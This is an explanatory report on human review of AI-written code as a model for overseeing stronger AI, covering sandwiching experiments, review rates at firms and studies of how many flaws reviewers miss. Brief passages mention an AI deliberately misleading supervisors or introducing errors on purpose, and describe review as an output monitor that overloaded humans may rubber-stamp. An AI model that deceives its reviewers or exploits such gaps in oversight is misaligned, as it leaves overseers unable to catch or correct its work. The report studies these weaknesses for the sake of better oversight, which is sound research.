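# Human review of AI-written code as a test case for overseeing stronger AI

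## How does reviewing AI-written code resemble supervising stronger AI?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to software before the project accepts it. Programmers have done this in some form since the 1970s, and for most of that time both the author and the reviewer were people. AI systems now write much of the code that reviewers see, faster than anyone can read it and sometimes better than the reviewer could have written it. Reviewers must therefore accept or refuse a machine's work without being able to check all of it, a difficulty that AI safety researchers expected with future systems. Software teams keep records of who approved each change and what broke afterwards, so researchers can measure how well this supervision works.

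### One change, from request to merge

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers cancel an order within an hour of placing it. Someone describes the feature in an "issue", an entry in the project's task list, and assigns it to a coding agent, an AI system that completes programming tasks with little human input. According to GitHub, which hosts software projects, its Copilot agent plans the work, opens a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase), writes the code, runs the tests and asks a person to review the result.

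The tests are small programs that run the new code and compare what happens with what should happen. One test might place an order, cancel it ten minutes later and check that the refund goes out. If nobody wrote a test for an order that has already shipped, the tests pass whether or not the agent's code handles that case.

The reviewer then opens the diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three options for the reviewer: leave general comments, approve the change as ready to merge, or request changes that the author should make first. If the reviewer requests changes, the agent revises its work and resubmits it, which can take several rounds. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* requires a human other than the developer who asked for the change to approve the agent's pull request before it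 merges. Merging adds the change to the shared codebase. From there it goes into production, the live system that customers use.

Formally, AI-written code goes through the same review procedure as human-written code. In *Agentic Code Review*, however, the software engineer Osmani (2026) points out that a human author knew why the change looked the way it did, and that review consisted largely of checking that reasoning. An agent also reasons, but the tools usually discard its reasoning once the diff exists. The reviewer then has to reconstruct the intention from the code, and may be the first person to look at it.

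### What review was for, and why it kept up

Formal review goes back to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM described "code inspections", in which a group examined a program together in planned stages. Inspections took a lot of effort, up to three percent of a project's total according to *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents have made human inspection unnecessary. Most companies later moved to a lighter version, in which one or two colleagues read the diff in a software tool on their own schedule and comment beside the lines.

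Finding defects was the main reason for reviewing code, but not the only one. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft in 2012, and 44% ranked finding defects as their first motive. Another 39% ranked improving the code's readability and consistency first. Smaller groups named spreading knowledge through the team or keeping aware of colleagues' work. Managers added a motive closer to accountability, which was that nobody should be able to change the code "secretly".

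Bacchelli and Bird also sorted 570 review comments by subject. Only 14% concerned defects, and most of those were small logic errors. Based on their evidence, the most likely explanation is that finding defects requires a deeper understanding of the change than almost any other part of review, and reviewers found understanding the hardest part. The 14% figure does not measure how many defects reviewers missed, since nobody knew how many there were to find. Still, programmers seem to have expected review to find more bugs than it did, well before any AI was involved.

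Review at least kept pace with the writing of code. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examined records of about nine million changes at Google. An early employee had introduced review there mainly so that developers would write code that others could understand. The median change touched 24 lines. Automated tests ran before a change could go in, and one reviewer was usually enough. The median developer wrote about three changes a week, reviewed four, and spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing. Osmani says review kept pace because, luckily, a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it.

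The Google figures suggest a second reason. The people who wrote code also reviewed it, so a company that hired more programmers got more reviewers too. A coding agent increases the amount of code to review without increasing the number of people who can review it.

Code used to take longer to write than to review, but now review takes longer. One practitioner interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing an AI-assisted change by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. Others in the study also described growing pressure on review.

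Organizations disagree about how to respond. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company, describes the two extremes. The company StrongDM forbids human review in its instructions to its agents. OWASP, which publishes security guidance, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a widely used operating system, require a human to review every pull request, partly on the ground that a person must be responsible for the result. Better AI reviewers might settle the disagreement about finding defects, but it is not obvious that they would settle the one about responsibility.

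### The oversight problem

The same difficulty arises whenever a person supervises a capable AI system. There may be too much work to read, or it may be too hard to follow or too unfamiliar to judge. Code review already has examples of all three. An agent can produce a thousand lines of code in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. As for difficulty, Maja Trębacz, who works on automated code review at OpenAI, has described dismissing an AI reviewer's comment on her code as wrong and finding only after an hour of digging that it was right. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review.

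Scalable oversight methods are meant to keep human supervision of AI reliable as the AI's output grows in volume and difficulty. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) set the standard that supervision should stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance, even where a model knows things its supervisors do not or is deliberately misleading them.

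In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on code review, Trębacz (2025) argued that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. If it falls behind, developers enter what Trębacz calls the "oh no zone", where they no longer have reliable control. An AI might then introduce a serious error, by accident or on purpose. Trębacz is more frightened by a slower danger, that people might accept so much code that they stop understanding their own systems and miss small failures. Automated review can help people keep up, and OpenAI uses it on every internal pull request, but a person then has to decide how far to trust the automated reviewer.

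### Testing supervision when the supervisor cannot check

Research on scalable oversight is hard to evaluate because if nobody can check the AI's work, nobody can tell whether the supervision succeeded. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. In this approach, which Cotra called "sandwiching", researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then help the weaker group reach the judgements that the stronger group would have made. In Cotra's first example, expert engineers would train a model to write short functions, and researchers would then look for a way for people who cannot program to get equally good results from it.

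Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design. The non-experts may question, cross-examine or retrain the model, but they may not consult the experts or their writing. They stop when they are convinced that the model is doing the task well. The experts then judge whether the non-experts were right. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers change the method and start again. The aim is a method reliable enough to work on the first attempt without expert correction, because there would be no experts to correct it when the system is stronger than every human.

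Their own trial was a simplified version. One group of participants answered exam questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests up to professional level. Another group answered questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. The researchers used known correct answers in place of experts. Working alone, people got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions right. The language model alone, with the best prompting the researchers tried, got 66% and 67%. People who could chat with the model got 75% and 77%, better than either alone but below the published estimates of 90% and 94% for experts.

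The result is encouraging, but the study has large limitations. Each group had five members, and the researchers excluded one from each for doing too well unaided to count as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which no real supervisor does. More worryingly, access to the model raised people's average confidence on the exam questions by 26 points but their accuracy by only 18. Even when the group's pooled answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong about one time in five. The model dates from 2022 and is far weaker than current ones, so the size of the gains is little guide to how much current models would help. But people may well still believe fluent wrong answers.

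### How the two cases line up

A programmer reviewing an agent's pull request is in much the same position as Bowman's non-experts. The programmer has no answer key but can often question an AI helper. Whether the programmer judged the code correctly becomes clear only later, if ever, when a specialist examines it more closely or it fails in use.

| In code review | In supervising stronger AI |
|---|---|
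| Author: the coding agent that wrote the change | The AI system whose work or conduct is in question |
| Reviewer: the programmer who reads the diff | The human supervisor, perhaps with other AI systems to help |
| Test: a program that runs the code and checks the result | Any check that does not rely on the AI's own account of its work |
| Merge decision: approve the change or send it back | The decision to act on the AI's output, or to keep using the system |
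| Production failure: a crash, a security breach, a wrong refund | Harm that appears only after people have relied on the AI |

Trębacz calls code review a natural "output monitor", a check on what an AI has produced before it becomes part of a larger system, and points out that developers already use and trust code review. The resemblance is weakest in the last row of the table, because a team can usually withdraw a faulty release.

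For review to work as oversight in either column, someone has to examine the work, see what is wrong with it and be able to act on what they see. A recorded approval does not prove that anyone examined the work, because a reviewer can approve a change without reading it. Reviewers who do read a change can still miss what is wrong with it. One senior developer told Bacchelli and Bird of reviews in which a colleague had commented on the formatting and missed a security problem. Whether reviewers can act on what they see depends on the rules and the tools. Google required an approval before a change could go in, but Sadowski and colleagues note that CodeFlow, Microsoft's review tool, did not stop authors from submitting unapproved changes.

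A weakness at any one of these steps limits how many flawed changes review can stop. Suppose reviewers properly read 80% of flawed changes, recognise the flaw in half of those they read, and get 90% of the recognised flaws fixed. Review then stops 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of the flawed changes. Getting every recognised flaw fixed would raise that figure only to 40%, while better recognition could raise it to as much as 72%.

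### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates measure how well a reviewer recognises flaws. The catch rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of flawed changes that the reviewer identifies as flawed. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags or rejects.

For example, a reviewer might see ten pull requests, four flawed and six sound, and reject three of the flawed ones and two of the sound ones. The catch rate is then three out of four, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is two out of six, or 33%.

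Neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate means much without the other. A reviewer who rejects all ten changes has a perfect catch rate but is useless, because the false-alarm rate is also 100%. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a study of AI models as reviewers of code from other AI systems, reports a similar case. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective changes but also rejected 62% of the sound ones. It rejected most changes and was only slightly more likely to reject a defective one than a sound one.

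False alarms matter because someone has to look into each one. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the written account of OpenAI's work on automated review, express the value of a review comment as

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of human verification) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

As an invented example, suppose a correct comment saves 100 minutes of later repair, checking any comment takes 20 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 30. A comment with a 60% chance of being right then saves an average of 60 − 20 − 12 = 28 minutes. At a 30% chance, it wastes an average of 11 minutes (30 − 20 − 21 = −11), so a developer who receives many such comments has good reason to stop reading them.

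Calculating either rate also requires knowing which four of the ten changes were flawed. An experimenter can know this by planting the flaws. A software team doing ordinary work has only its reviewers' verdicts and whatever breaks later, so it can count the flaws it caught far more easily than the ones it missed.

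## How much AI-written code do people still review?

People at companies still seem to review most AI-written code. But at one company whose records researchers examined closely, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as AI multiplied the amount of code. On public software projects, how much people review depends heavily on what counts as a review.

### How much code AI writes

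*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026 AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests at a mid-sized company that sells business software, up from almost none a year earlier. The figure relies on the company's own labels for changes it attributes to AI, and the researchers had no control over how carefully it applied them. The company doesn't limit its developers' use of AI tools, so its share is probably higher than most companies'.

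Broader surveys tend to measure whether developers use AI, not how much of their code it writes. In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, over 70% of developers reported using AI daily (cited in He et al.). A few companies rely on AI much more heavily. According to Newman and colleagues, OpenAI and StrongDM have built software "factories", in which agents do the development with little or no human involvement.

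Any percentage also depends on whether code is counted in lines or in pull requests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that developers who adopt every generation of AI coding tool produce about 17 times as many lines of code as before, but only 2.5 times as many pull requests. AI's share of a company's lines could therefore be much higher than its share of the pull requests.

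### What happens to review when a firm adopts agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), provides the broadest evidence on ordinary firms. Its data come from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies track their engineering teams' work. The records cover code and reviews on GitHub, calendars, and tasks in Jira, a program where teams list tasks and mark them done.

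Chen and Stratton could not randomly assign coding agents to firms, so they used the fact that firms adopted agents at different times. In a hypothetical example, one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. Between March and August, the average time to approve a pull request rises from 20 hours to 32 at the first firm and from 20 to 22 at the second. The second firm had no agents yet, so its two-hour increase reflects changes that affected both firms. The method attributes the first firm's other ten hours to agents.

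This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, works only if both firms would have changed in the same way without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because security checks, legal approval and small trials delay adoption by very different amounts at different firms, for reasons that have little to do with growth. That is plausible, but if a firm reorganised its teams in the month it bought agents, the estimated effect of the agents would include the effect of the reorganisation.

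The paper has changed as the data have grown. The August 2026 version covered 718 firms up to March. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, an essay by a software writer that reports these results:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
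| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer to start | +59.9% |
| Length of the review once started | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Jira tasks completed | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. Agents have thus moved human work at these firms from writing code to reviewing it, but review has still fallen behind.

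The August version estimated a 23% rise in pull requests and ruled out a rise in completed work of more than 12%. The newer estimate for completed work, 13.7%, is just above that limit. Agents may be starting to increase the amount of work that gets finished, although the sample of firms also changed. The slowdown in review may be fairly recent. When Jellyfish presented a preliminary version of the research, covering 500 companies, it said pull requests in its own data were moving faster.

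### Why much more code yields little more software

Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap in different data. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools privately. With all the tools combined, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that users can install).

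Demirer and colleagues explain this by saying that each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with new human effort, and that one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. This means that if human effort became 1% more expensive relative to AI output, producers would change the ratio of the two by only about 0.25%. If the elasticity were zero, producers could not change the ratio at all, just as a bicycle maker cannot save on wheels by buying more frames.

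A single stage with this elasticity has the form

output = (0.5A⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the AI's output and H is the human effort applied to it. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. The equal weights of 0.5 are illustrative, and the model in the paper stacks several stages.

If A and H both start at 1, software output is 1. If the AI then produces ten times as much while human effort stays the same, the sum in the brackets becomes 0.0005 + 0.5 = 0.5005, and software output rises by about 26%, to 1.26. Doubling the AI's production instead would have raised software output by 21%, and no increase, however large, could raise it by more than about 26%. Doubling human effort after the tenfold increase would roughly double software output, from 1.26 to 2.51.

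H stands for all the human work that follows the writing of code, so the estimate does not isolate review. People also have to decide what to build and when to release it. Some of the missing output may be software that few people wanted, since Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the marketplaces they examined but no increase in total use. Chen and Stratton's approval times are more direct evidence that review itself causes delays.

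Firms have a strong reason to speed up review. Woodruff reports a five-year simulation from Chen and Stratton's model in which software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. Five-year simulations of an industry changing this quickly deserve little trust as forecasts, but executives will notice the difference. A company can shorten approval times by making changes smaller and easier to understand or by approving them with less scrutiny, and Woodruff points out that the two look the same on a dashboard.

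### Has review become a formality?

Many programmers suspect that firms have already chosen to review code less closely. Woodruff had written that most teams approve code with little scrutiny when output rises, but withdrew the claim days later after reading Chen and Stratton. Approvals had become slower and comments more common, the opposite of what should happen if reviewers were barely checking the code. Woodruff now thinks review is working as a safeguard, and that approvals take longer because reviewers are catching weak code and sending it back.

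That is probably part of the explanation. Chen and Stratton's August version also found that a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents. Zhong and colleagues' study of 278,790 review conversations, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, provides further evidence. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), it found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

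The steady number of bug reports is weaker evidence than it looks. Firms completed only slightly more work, so users had little additional software in which to find bugs. Chen and Stratton also have no data on incidents such as outages. One of the 21 people they interviewed, an engineer, described outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code. Firms that pay for software to analyse their engineering are also presumably more disciplined than average, as Woodruff concedes.

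In 2025, the vendor Faros AI reported that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, while their review time rose 91% and their bug counts rose 9%. The data covered over 10,000 developers, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). These teams may differ from others in many ways, so AI may not be the cause. Even taken at face value, the figures don't show a collapse in quality, because bugs rose much less than merged pull requests.

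#### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues had records detailed enough to show more than averages. In June 2025, their company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

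| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Nearly all of the decline in human review was therefore a decline in reviews with comments. But the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

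People at the company did more reviewing in April 2026 than in early 2025, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew much faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, pull requests with written human comments rose from about 39 to 65, while those that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

Reviewers do not seem to have gone easier on AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, controlling for size. AI-labeled pull requests were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. This may reconcile the company's experience with the Harvard results, because reviews can grow longer and draw more comments on average while more changes receive no human review.

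The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss incidents and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The evidence also comes from one company with an explicit target and generous AI budgets, and other companies may not have pushed their reviewers so hard.

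#### What a silent approval means

Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 codebases and found that 62% of approvals contained no words. In the same codebases, silent approvals had become 8.5 percentage points more common since 2022, after a period with no change. They must already have been common before coding agents arrived, though, and a reviewer may approve silently after reading a change carefully and finding nothing to add. Reviewsaur also has an interest in the result, since it sells a tool meant to make reviewers understand what they approve.

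Reviewsaur also counted 509 approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the diff. These are a small share of the sample, but 509 is only a minimum for the number of approvals given without reading the diff, since a reviewer can leave a page open for an hour without reading it.

Reviewers may also write fewer comments because they are looking for different things. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More than half said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. The median respondent reported spending six to ten hours a week on review, which suggests that it is more than a formality. But interviewees also described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help with review did not report less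 difficulty keeping up.

#### Public projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that AI agents made to fairly popular open-source projects on GitHub. About 61% received no review from a person or an AI, and the paper's counts imply that a person reviewed only about 16%.

In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's, so the low review rates above don't show that reviewers neglect agents' code in particular. The sample also includes pull requests that nobody merged, so many of the unreviewed ones may never have reached users.

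In the same projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues caution against treating such activity as independent evaluation. Their category for the remaining human comments also includes some that aren't evaluation, such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

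Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied only merged pull requests in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They report that over half of those written by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to 14%, the steady rate for human-written ones. Developers seem to have decided that agents' work needed more review.

Even this result depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent to make it. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems better for oversight, because someone who described a task badly may not notice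 the mistake when the agent follows that description. Microsoft's rule that a second person must approve the Copilot agent's work addresses this case.

Companies and open-source projects probably differ because they have different power over reviewers. An employer can require approval and pay people to provide it. A volunteer who maintains a public project has no obligation to review a stranger's pull request and may leave it unread. Where a project has one active maintainer, the person who runs the agent may be the only one able to review the result. Reviewsaur concluded, however, that companies were no more careful in reviewing code than other projects, although they never skipped approval.

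### The scarce reviewers

Hiring more programmers would not quickly solve companies' shortage of reviewers, because most reviewers already know the code they review. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data.

Suppose three people understand how an online shop handles payments, and agents double the number of changes to that part of the code. Ten new programmers could read every changed line and still not know that a refund must never go out before the warehouse confirms a return. Until the new programmers learn such rules, often from the same three people, those three will have to review the changes themselves or accept less informed reviews. Unfamiliar code was slow to review even before AI, as Bacchelli and Bird's survey found.

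Review also tends to fall on very few people. In a typical codebase in Reviewsaur's sample, one person gave 40% of the approvals, and the amount of code going to the busiest reviewer had grown 47% since 2022. The average load per reviewer can therefore look manageable even when the person whose judgement matters most is overwhelmed.

Developers surveyed by Newman et al. favoured measures that save reviewers' time. They wanted code authors to do more checking before submitting a change, and organizations to write down what experienced staff know so that AI tools could use it. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer look at. The company they studied had set its target in merged pull requests, a number that goes up whether or not anyone has read the code.

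## How many flaws do reviewers find in AI-written code?

In experiments published since 2024, programmers found roughly 40% to 50% of the flaws in the code they checked. In the experiments where researchers asked about confidence, programmers were nearly as confident when they missed a flaw as when they found one. It is unclear whether flaws in AI-written code are harder to see than flaws in people's code. But agents write so much code that reviewers could let through many more flaws than before, even if they find the same share.

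### An agent that is sometimes wrong

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python a coding agent and six small tasks of the kind a gym might need, such as calculating what each member owes. In each of two rounds of three tasks, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, failed visibly on another, and contained a silent defect on the third, meaning a flaw in code that passes the checks provided. Participants saw a comment explaining what had gone wrong after a visible failure, but nothing alerted them to a silent defect.

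Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, ask the agent questions and reopen the list of requirements. Their code had to pass the automated checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%): 10 of 36 (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. After each task, they also rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement on a scale from 1 to 5. They chose 4 or 5 in 79% of the cases where they had not fixed the defect. In the second round, their average confidence was 4.22 when they had fixed the defect and 3.94 when they had not, so confidence was a poor guide to whether the defect had been fixed.

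The time people spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. People seem to have had some sense of how thoroughly they had checked, but much less of whether it was enough.

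The overall figure also hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again in the last step | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
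| Attendance | Lists a member in only one class, even after two visits | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

The defect that almost everyone missed was a single comparison that used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". It causes an error only when one class ends exactly when the next begins. If the six defects had been different, the overall rate could easily have been 20% or 60%.

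### Where the checking failed

The billing task was the easiest, but it shows how a check can miss what it is meant to catch. If a member pays $50 for a class and then gets the $50 back, the balance should be zero. The agent's code treats the refund like a cancelled charge and ignores it, so it gives a balance of $50.

A participant who reruns the supplied example sees nothing wrong. Asking the agent to "check the code" may not help if the request doesn't mention refunds. A more thoughtful participant might test a cancelled charge, but the code handles those correctly. To expose the defect, someone has to test a charge together with a refund, or read the code and notice that the subtraction is missing. They then have to realise that $50 is the wrong answer, correct the code and check the correction.

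Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 attempts through these steps:

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
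| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants recognised 32 of the 71 defects (45%) and fixed 28 of them. Most misses happened because the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the problem. An AI reviewer that suggested the refund test might have helped with these, but it would have done less for the five people who had the evidence and misread it.

Participants were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but they recognised 54% of the defects through targeted checks, up from 31% in the first. Practice and feedback may each explain some of this improvement. One participant who had expected three successes learned of a failure, suspected a trap and checked more carefully from then on. Reviewers at work rarely find out within the hour which approvals were mistakes, so the first-round figure of 27.8% is probably closer to what the same people would manage in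 ordinary work.

### How far the result carries

The defects were easier to find in the experiment than they would be at a company, because each task involved a single short function with a complete list of requirements, and participants knew that the checks were incomplete. In a large codebase, a change may break a rule found in a file the reviewer never opens.

Other features of the study made the defects harder to find. Nothing depended on the code, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort for that reason. Most participants were also intermediate programmers. Beginners fixed 16.7% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. This suggests that skill matters, which would be a problem if programmers lose skill by handing their work to agents. But there were only seven advanced programmers with two silent defects each, so the 57.1%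 is eight fixes in fourteen attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 82%.

People who often used AI agents did no better at finding flaws than people who rarely used them. Experience with the tools apparently doesn't help, though the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, so vigilance may fade after a single success. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and participants did about as well on silent defects before a visible failure as after one.

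The results also don't include a false-alarm rate, so we can't tell whether the participants who fixed the most defects also changed code that was already correct. And participants were checking work they had requested themselves, which is different from reviewing a colleague's pull request. This kind of checking is common, though. Many of the agent pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues studied had no human reviewer other than the person who requested the work.

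### Professional reviewers and human-written code

Professionals reviewing human-written code did not do much better. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The experiment predates today's coding agents, so it is useful mainly as a historical baseline.

The researchers planted 48 issues in six small programs, which had Java and Python versions of 75 to 528 lines. They avoided issues that would be very easy to spot, such as bugs that crash the program. One bug made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. About 70% of the issues made the code harder to maintain without making it work incorrectly.

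Developers who reviewed the code without AI help found a median of 50% of the planted issues and took a median of 37 minutes. More experienced developers were more confident in their reviews but no more likely to find a given issue. *Looks Fine to Me* did find an effect of proficiency, but it included beginners, while nearly everyone in this study was a working professional. Differences among professionals may be too small to detect with 29 people.

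The gap between 50% and 39% does not isolate the difference between human and AI code, because the programs, the flaws and the people all differed, and Tufano and colleagues counted issues that developers reported rather than defects that they fixed. The baseline still shows that human reviewers were missing flaws before agents arrived. Tufano and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which the 106 participants were more likely to notice bugs in the files they inspected first.

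Developers working without AI help also commented on quite different lines from one another, so a second reviewer might find what the first one missed. As a rough estimate from the gym tasks, if two people had checked each task independently at the success rates in the table, at least one would have fixed the defect about 59% of the time, compared with 40% for one person. A second reviewer helps least when the flaw is hard for everyone. For the back-to-back classes, the chance would have risen only from 8% to 16%.

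#### Reviewing a summary instead of the code

Some researchers hope that people can review short statements of what an agent's code should do instead of reading all of the code. One such statement is an assertion, a line that raises an error if some condition is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge ten assertions each. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written all the assertions, including the wrong ones.

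One function, for example, returned the items that two lists share, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1]. A faulty assertion checked for [1, 1] instead, so it would have raised an error on the correct result.

The programmers caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly flagged 26% of the correct ones. They were about as confident when judging incorrect assertions as when judging correct ones.

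Suppose an agent writes 100 assertions, ten of them wrong. At these rates, people would accept about 67 of the 90 correct ones and five of the ten wrong ones. Their review would lower the share of wrong assertions only from 10% to about 7%, and they would reject about 23 correct ones. The models in this experiment are old, and newer ones presumably make fewer mistakes, but nothing suggests that the remaining mistakes would be easier to spot.

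### Harder to see, or only more numerous?

If agents write much more code at a similar flaw rate, they produce more flaws in total. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled. If the same share of changes were flawed and reviewers caught the same share of flaws, about three times as many flaws would have got past them.

It is less clear whether a given amount of AI-written code contains more flaws than human-written code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports about 4,000 fewer defective samples from AI models than from human developers in Python, but 22,000 more in Java. The AI-written code more often contained serious security weaknesses, such as passwords or keys written directly into the program.

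Counts of flaws in AI-written code depend heavily on what counts as a defect. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automated code checkers over human and AI samples and found defects in 62% of the Python samples from Alibaba's Qwen models. One extremely common defect in the AI samples was a function that accepted an input it never used, which is untidy but often harmless, and which a free tool can find without a human reviewer. These counts give little information about the flaws that matter most for oversight, which are those that no tool reports.

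There is less evidence on whether flaws in AI-written code are harder to see. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found most kinds of AI bug easy to identify. The hard ones were misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases, which are also the most like developers' own mistakes. If that is right, AI code is hardest to review when its bugs resemble human ones. But researchers disagree about how close the resemblance is. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one study in which OpenAI's Codex made many of the same mistakes as people, and another that identified ten bug patterns unlike human ones.

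Experiments with labels come closer to a controlled comparison. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision labelled as written by a person or an AI. The results statistically supported an effect of code complexity, but not of the label. Participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

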